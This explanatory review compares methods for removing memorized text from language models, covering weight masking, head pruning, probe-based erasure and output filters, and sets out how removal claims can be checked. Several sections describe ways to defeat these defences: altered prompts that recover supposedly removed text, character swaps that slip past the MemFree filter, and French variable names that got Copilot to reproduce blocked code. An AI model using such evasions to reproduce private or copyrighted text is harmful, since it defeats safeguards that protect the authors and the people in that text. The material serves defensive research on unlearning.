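Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared 17 methods in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. To reduce the computation needed for testing, they trained small models called TinyMem, with 0.4 to 9.6 million parameters, on number sequences or Wikipedia text, and planted two kinds of sequences in the training data. "Noise" sequences have some tokens shifted by 1, so that 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. No rule predicts where the shifts fall, so a model that produces the altered continuation from the clean opening must have memorized it. "Backdoor" sequences contain a trigger,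 after which a single token repeats to the end. Noise is the better stand-in for memorized text because a backdoor follows a simple rule.

The table shows some of the results for a four-layer language model.

| Method | Noise: memorized | Noise: perplexity | Backdoor: memorized | Backdoor: perplexity | Time, noise / backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 13.1% | 56.9 | 100% | 63.2 | |
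| Fine-tuning on all the other data | 0% | 51.7 | 0% | 57.6 | 3,647 s / 3,649 s |
| Hard Concrete (neurons) | 0% | 69.9 | 100% | 63.0 | 1 s / 2 s |
| Zero-out (neurons) | 0% | 57.3 | 100% | 63.0 | 27 s / 58 s |
| Subnet (weights) | 0% | 60.4 | 96.8% | 109.8 | 0.7 s / 0.2 s |
| BalancedSubnet (weights) | 0% | 57.2 | 0% | 71.9 | 93 s / 918 s |

Nearly every method that edits the finished model removes the noise, and they differ mainly in how much they damage the model. The backdoor is much harder to remove. Of the 11 methods that switch off neurons or weights, only BalancedSubnet succeeds, and it raises perplexity by 14 percent.

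Fine-tuning on the other data gives the best result in both columns, but Sakarvadia and colleagues reject it as too slow. Rejecting it seems harsh for the backdoor, where fine-tuning takes four times as long as BalancedSubnet but leaves a better model. For Pythia, slowness does rule it out, because five passes over all the other training data would take more compute than the original training run.

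### BalancedSubnet

BalancedSubnet learns which weights to remove:

1. Give every weight a random score.
2. Temporarily set a fixed share of the weights to zero, choosing those with the largest scores (ignoring the sign).
3. Run the model on a mixture of memorized sequences and ordinary ones, and compute

$$L=w\,\ell_{\text{ordinary}}-(1-w)\,\ell_{\text{memorized}}.$$

4. Adjust the scores to lower $L$, leaving the weights themselves alone.
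5. Restore the weights and repeat. After the last pass, set the chosen weights to zero for good.

A low $L$ means the model predicts ordinary text well and memorized text badly. The number $w$ sets the balance between the two, and the researchers tried values from 0.5 to 0.9. Each weight is either in or out, and this yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so the program uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the choice as gradual when updating the scores. Subnet is the same method without the term for ordinary text.

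To test the methods on Pythia, Sakarvadia and colleagues used the memorized sequences that Chang and colleagues had collected, with 32-token prompts and 40-token continuations. The collection includes some sequences that the models reproduce nearly, but not exactly, so the unedited models fail the stricter exact-match test on those.

| Method | 2.8B: memorized | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: memorized | 6.9B: perplexity |
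|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Hard Concrete (neurons) | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Slimming (neurons) | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Activations (neurons) | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Greedy (weights) | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 |
| Subnet (weights) | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet (weights) | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

(These perplexities are nearly four times those that Chang and colleagues report for the same models, so they should be compared only with each other.)

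BalancedSubnet took 89 seconds on the 2.8B model and just under four minutes on the 6.9B model. Greedy, which removes weights one at a time, took about ten hours on the larger model. Results were similar at four checkpoints between steps 36,000 and 143,000.

### Why masking weights works better

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that weight-level methods work better than neuron-level ones because they are more precise. As a group, the weight-level methods remove more memorized text from Pythia, but most of them also do more damage to the model, which seems inconsistent with greater precision. The exception is BalancedSubnet. In the 2.8B model, it leaves about as much memorized text as the neuron-level methods Hard Concrete and Activations, but raises perplexity by 5 percent, compared with their 44 and 27 percent.

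The term for ordinary text seems to matter at least as much as working with single weights. Adding it to Subnet cuts the 2.8B model's perplexity from 30.1 to 23.0, with almost no change in how much text the model recites. None of the neuron-level methods include such a term, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from masking weights. The researchers also credit BalancedSubnet with ranking weights across the whole model, but their pseudocode selects them layer by layer.

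BalancedSubnet also does not show that the memorized text is stored in a few weights. Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed roughly 2 to 10 percent of all weights in Pythia, while most other weight-level methods removed less than 0.01 percent. Even 2 percent of the 2.8B model is more than 50 million weights.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the mask was fitted to the same memorized sequences that the test counts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked at memorized text outside the set used for fitting, using OLMo-2 7B. Their own method, which doesn't need a list of texts to remove, keeps the directions in the weights along which the loss is curved on average and removes the flat ones. A single memorized text makes the loss sharply curved in certain directions, but these differ from text to text, so they look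 flat in the average. Directions that most texts use stay curved.

It did as well as BalancedSubnet on the targeted texts, and the two held up similarly when the researchers altered the prompts. It also removed far more of the memorized text that neither method had targeted, and the edited model had lower perplexity. But the edited model was worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, which a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed. Removing untargeted text may also be unwelcome if users expect the model to know the opening of a famous speech.

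### Removing attention heads

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, published in October 2026, looks for heads that the model can do without on a standard language test, without checking whether they are involved in memorization. It then switches those heads off and counts how many memorized sequences the model still produces.

Each head gets a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, which the program rounds to off or on. With the model's own weights frozen, it trains the gates for 1,000 steps to minimize

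$$\max(0,\ \ell_{\text{gated}}-\ell_{\text{original}})+\lambda\sum_h g_h .$$

There is no penalty as long as the loss is no higher than the original model's, so the second term is free to push gates towards zero. The losses come from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. A sequence counts as reproduced if the model gets as many continuation tokens right as there are prompt tokens. These are the WikiText results for the two Pythia models, with 20,000 memorized sequences each:

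| Model | Heads off | WikiText perplexity | Reproduced, 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B, intact | 0 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2.8B, guided | 396 | 7.32 | 4,726 | 2,875 | 4,770 |
| 2.8B, random | 396 | 18.30 | 5,365 | 4,326 | 4,661 |
| 6.9B, intact | 0 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 6.9B, guided | 374 | 6.73 | 4,221 | 3,500 | 4,202 |
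| 6.9B, random | 374 | 17.20 | 4,905 | 4,751 | 4,310 |

Switching off 396 random heads in the 2.8B model achieves over 90 percent of the guided method's effect on 32-token recitation, and slightly more than its full effect at 50 tokens. Choosing the heads carefully therefore does little to reduce recitation, but it does protect performance on WikiText. The paper correctly notes that a badly damaged model will fail to recite anything, so switching off random heads is no use as a remedy. But because random heads work about as well, the reduction in recitation is not evidence that the selected heads are memory heads.

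The perplexity figures are weak evidence of the model's other abilities, because the test articles, though different from those that guided the pruning, came from the same collection. A model that has lost 39 percent of its heads and predicts Wikipedia slightly better than before may have become specialized for Wikipedia. Much of what Pythia memorizes is code, so if the pruned model can no longer write code, much of its memorized text will disappear for that reason alone. Measuring perplexity on unmemorized code or running the WikiText-pruned model on LAMBADA would settle this, but the paper reports each pruned model only on the benchmark that guided its pruning.

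Some of the counts also look odd. The intact Pythia models reproduce exactly 20,000 sequences at every length, but Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the sequences they sampled from the same public list. The researchers who ran the removal experiments either discarded the failures beforehand or assumed a perfect starting score, which would exaggerate the drop. The paper also tests GPT-2 XL, and there the random controls in the two experiments have identical counts even though they remove different numbers of heads. This is probably a copying error.

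Exact matching also makes the effect look larger. If errors were independent, a model that exactly reproduces 2,875 of 20,000 continuations would still get about 94 percent of their tokens right. The 2.8B model also remains unusually confident on memorized text. The gap between its two highest token scores, before conversion to probabilities, falls from 8.8 to 3.6, compared with 1.9 for unmemorized text. The paper describes the method as a way to reduce recitation while the model runs, not as unlearning.

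### Erasing an internal signal

A model might stop reciting a text and still recognize it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tests for this with a linear probe on the residual stream. The researchers paired each memorized text, such as a software licence that begins "Permission is hereby granted", with a similar one they wrote that the model had not memorized. They trained the probe on all pairs but one and tested it on the remaining pair, so that it could not succeed by learning particular sentences. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure on two sets of unmemorized paraphrases and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the original pairs. The difference, averaged over the layers, was 0.27 to 0.33 for Pythia models from 70M to 1B.

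Some of that difference is unrelated to memorization. An untrained Pythia-70M with random weights scores 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model. Training does contribute to the signal, since it peaks in a middle layer of the trained model but in the first layer of the random one. But more than half of the average could come from the wording of the texts.

Recitation also doesn't seem to depend on the signal. When the researchers removed the probe's direction at the layer where the signal was strongest, the signal there fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the log-probability of the memorized text fell by at most 0.116 per token. Slonski's probe direction in Pythia 1B had a much larger effect on recitation, so directions that detect memorization differ in how much they affect recitation.

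Probe-Geometry Alignment, the method that gives the paper its name, trains the model until a memorized text and its control look the same along the probe's direction. The penalty at layer $d$ is the average over pairs of

$$\left(\hat w_d\cdot\left[h_d(\text{memorized})-h_d(\text{control})\right]\right)^2,$$

where $h_d$ is the residual stream and $\hat w_d$ is the probe's direction. Ordinary training on other text protects the model's abilities. The direction shifts as the model changes, so for Pythia-70M the program fits a new probe every 25 steps.

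The paper compares this with four other methods on Pythia-70M. Negative preference optimization is a form of gradient ascent that weakens as the text becomes less probable. Representation misdirection scrambles the model's internal response to the text, and refusal tuning trains the model to decline.

| Method | Fall in log-probability per memorized token | Perplexity on other text | Probe accuracy, last layer |
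|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 191 | 93% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,199 | 93% |
| Negative preference optimization | 18.99 | 491 | 93% |
| Representation misdirection | 0.02 | 285 | 86% |
| Refusal tuning | 1.05 | 241 | 93% |
| Probe-Geometry Alignment | 3.25 | 216 | 100% |

A fall of 3.25 makes each token about 26 times less probable on average, while perplexity rises by 13 percent. No other method in the table lowers token probability as much with so small a rise in perplexity.

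The last row shows perfect probe accuracy, even though the method trains against a probe. A fresh probe classified every test text wrongly, so its raw accuracy was zero. Swapping its answers would make them all correct, which means the information is still there. The table therefore gives the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. Any check of a removal that uses a probe needs the same correction, because an auditor could otherwise mistake zero accuracy for proof of erasure.

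The last column can't support much more than that. The value of 93 percent matches 13 correct answers out of 14, so most of these methods differ by one text or none. Shuffled labels can also score this high, since the 95th percentile of their best result across five layers is 93 percent.

How much of the signal disappears depends on the probe. The method had not trained against a probe that averaged over all token positions, and that probe still reached 91 to 96 percent accuracy in the middle layers. Training against it as well lowered its accuracy to 55 percent in one layer, but a more flexible classifier still reached 79 percent.

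None of this measures whether anyone could extract the text. People often recognize a poem they couldn't recite, and something similar may be true of an edited model. The paper leaves combining the probe with extraction tests to later work.

### Changing the prompt

Huang and colleagues tested extraction directly. They applied gradient ascent, sparse fine-tuning and neuron pruning to GPT-Neo 125M, using texts with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation that the model had memorized. They then tried about 1,000 altered prompts per text. Some started later in the text or ran up to 20 tokens into the continuation, and others had one word replaced with a similar word suggested by ChatGPT. The table gives the average length of the longest exact match, in tokens.

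| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of texts that the model reproduced in full rose from 22 to 56 percent. Even 22 percent is a poor result, because the model reproduced those texts when given the same prompt used to remove them.

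One of the texts is a notice from the California courts about unpublished opinions. After gradient ascent, the model began the notice correctly from the original prompt, then diverged from it partway through a rule number. When the prompt included the first digits of that number, the model completed the rest. Replacing the first few words of the original prompt with the single word "stay" restored the whole continuation. Gradient ascent had trained the model to go wrong at one particular point, which a small change to the prompt could bypass.

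Neuron pruning performed better in testing, but the model often repeated itself. Given the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet, it produced a line about travel over and over. When the prompt included more of the sonnet, it finished the poem correctly. Pruning lowered token accuracy on the target texts by only 25 percentage points, so the model could still predict much of each text one token at a time.

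The stress test favours recovery because it compares the best result from 1,000 prompts with the result from one, and because some prompts reveal part of the answer. Neuron pruning's rise from 4 to 14 tokens could partly reflect this. Running the same prompts on a model that had never trained on the texts would show how much. But luck can't explain the recovery of all 50 tokens of a text, especially in the example that was a string of random characters.

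An attacker can also keep the prompt and change how the model generates text. Hakimi and colleagues generated 21 outputs per prompt with greedy decoding, beam search and sampling, and counted a text as recovered if any output came close to it. After their method edited up to five neurons' output vectors per text in OLMo-7B, 24 percent of 634 texts were still recoverable, compared with 32 percent for REVS, the closest earlier method. These tests used only the original prompts, so also altering the prompts would probably recover more.

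### Blocking exact matches

A developer can also filter the model's output instead of changing the model. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes MemFree, a filter built for GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list taken from the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

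The list has to be fast to search, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an entry but occasionally reports one that isn't there. In their experiments it held only ten-token runs that occur at least ten times in the Pile. The guarantee against exact copying covers only those runs, so the model could still reproduce a letter that occurs once. Including every run would take about 40 gigabytes instead of 1.6.

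The MemFree filter made the output less similar to the training text at every model size, but some continuations remained close copies. When the filter blocks a token, the model can swap "and" for "&", misspell a word or change the spacing, and then continue the memorized text. One change in every ten tokens is enough to pass the filter, so the model could output a 50-token passage with 45 tokens intact.

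GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar filter, which blocked suggestions that matched public code. The filter correctly blocked a famous square-root function from the video game *Quake*. But when Ippolito and colleagues gave the variables French names, Copilot produced the function with French names throughout. It also produced the function when they began each line of the prompt with a comment mark.

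Exact matching therefore fails both as a defence and as a way to test whether a defence works. Even with no filter in place, up to twice as many GPT-Neo outputs counted as memorized when the researchers included close copies. Exact matching is even less reliable for long passages, because a copy of thousands of words will almost always contain a small error. For this reason, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts long passages that match nearly word for word and ignores short matches that could be coincidence.

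### Checking a claim of removal

Suppose a researcher claims that a method can remove 200 private letters from Pythia 1B. This is hard to test with texts from Pythia's own training data, because nobody has a copy of the model that never trained on them. Huang and colleagues' insertion method solves the problem. The researcher inserts 200 invented letters into the training data until the treatment model has memorized them, then applies the removal method to that model. If the removal is completely successful, the treatment model should behave like the control model, which never trained on the letters.

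1. Confirm that the treatment model recites the letters before the removal, on the same hardware and at the same numerical precision.
2. Hold back some prompts from the removal, including shifted and reworded ones, and give the control model the same number of attempts.
3. Count close copies and correct tokens as well as exact matches, and use sampling as well as greedy decoding.
4. Test abilities that did not guide the removal, such as writing code, and memorized quotations that the model ought to keep.
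5. Make a random edit that raises perplexity by the same amount, to see how much recitation any damage of that size would stop.
6. Train the edited model briefly on unrelated text and test it again. Studies cited in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* brought back supposedly removed content in this way, or just by storing the weights at lower precision.

The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

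| Test | Before removal | After removal | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies from the original prompts | 200 | 7 | 0 |
| Correct tokens, given the true text so far | 99.9% | 90% | 38% |
| Exact copies from any of 1,000 altered prompts | 200 | 64 | 0 |
| Close copies in 100 samples per letter | 200 | 51 | 0 |
| Exact copies after brief training on other text | 190 | 45 | 0 |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
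| Correct tokens in unmemorized code | 62% | 49% | 62% |

A paper that reported only exact copies and perplexity could claim to have removed 96.5 percent of the letters with almost no damage to the model. The other rows show that the model still retains most of the wording, reproduces a third of the letters when given other prompts, and has become worse at coding. The method suppresses the copies produced by the original prompts and shouldn't be called removal. If a random edit with the same perplexity also left about seven exact copies, even that suppression would not be due to the method's choice of weights.

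It's important to compare the edited model with the control on each test separately, because an average can hide a failure. *Nullify* (2026) tests a method that removes knowledge by steering a model's activations. Across six kinds of attack, the edited model revealed the answer 9.5 percent of the time on average, the same rate as a model retrained without the data. But it leaked more under some attacks and less under others, and when asked the question directly, it gave the answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent for the retrained model. Small models can also fail this comparison, as in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), where a fine-tuned Pythia-70M remained distinguishable from a retrained version after unlearning.

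Finally, removing text can make it easier to extract if an attacker has both the old and new models. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) shows that this can happen even when the developer retrains without the text, because the differences between the two models point to what was removed. Using both, the researchers extracted more of the deleted text than they could from the old model alone, in some cases twice as much. Every Pythia checkpoint is already public, so researchers can test removal methods on these models, but they can't remove memorized text from the copies already released.
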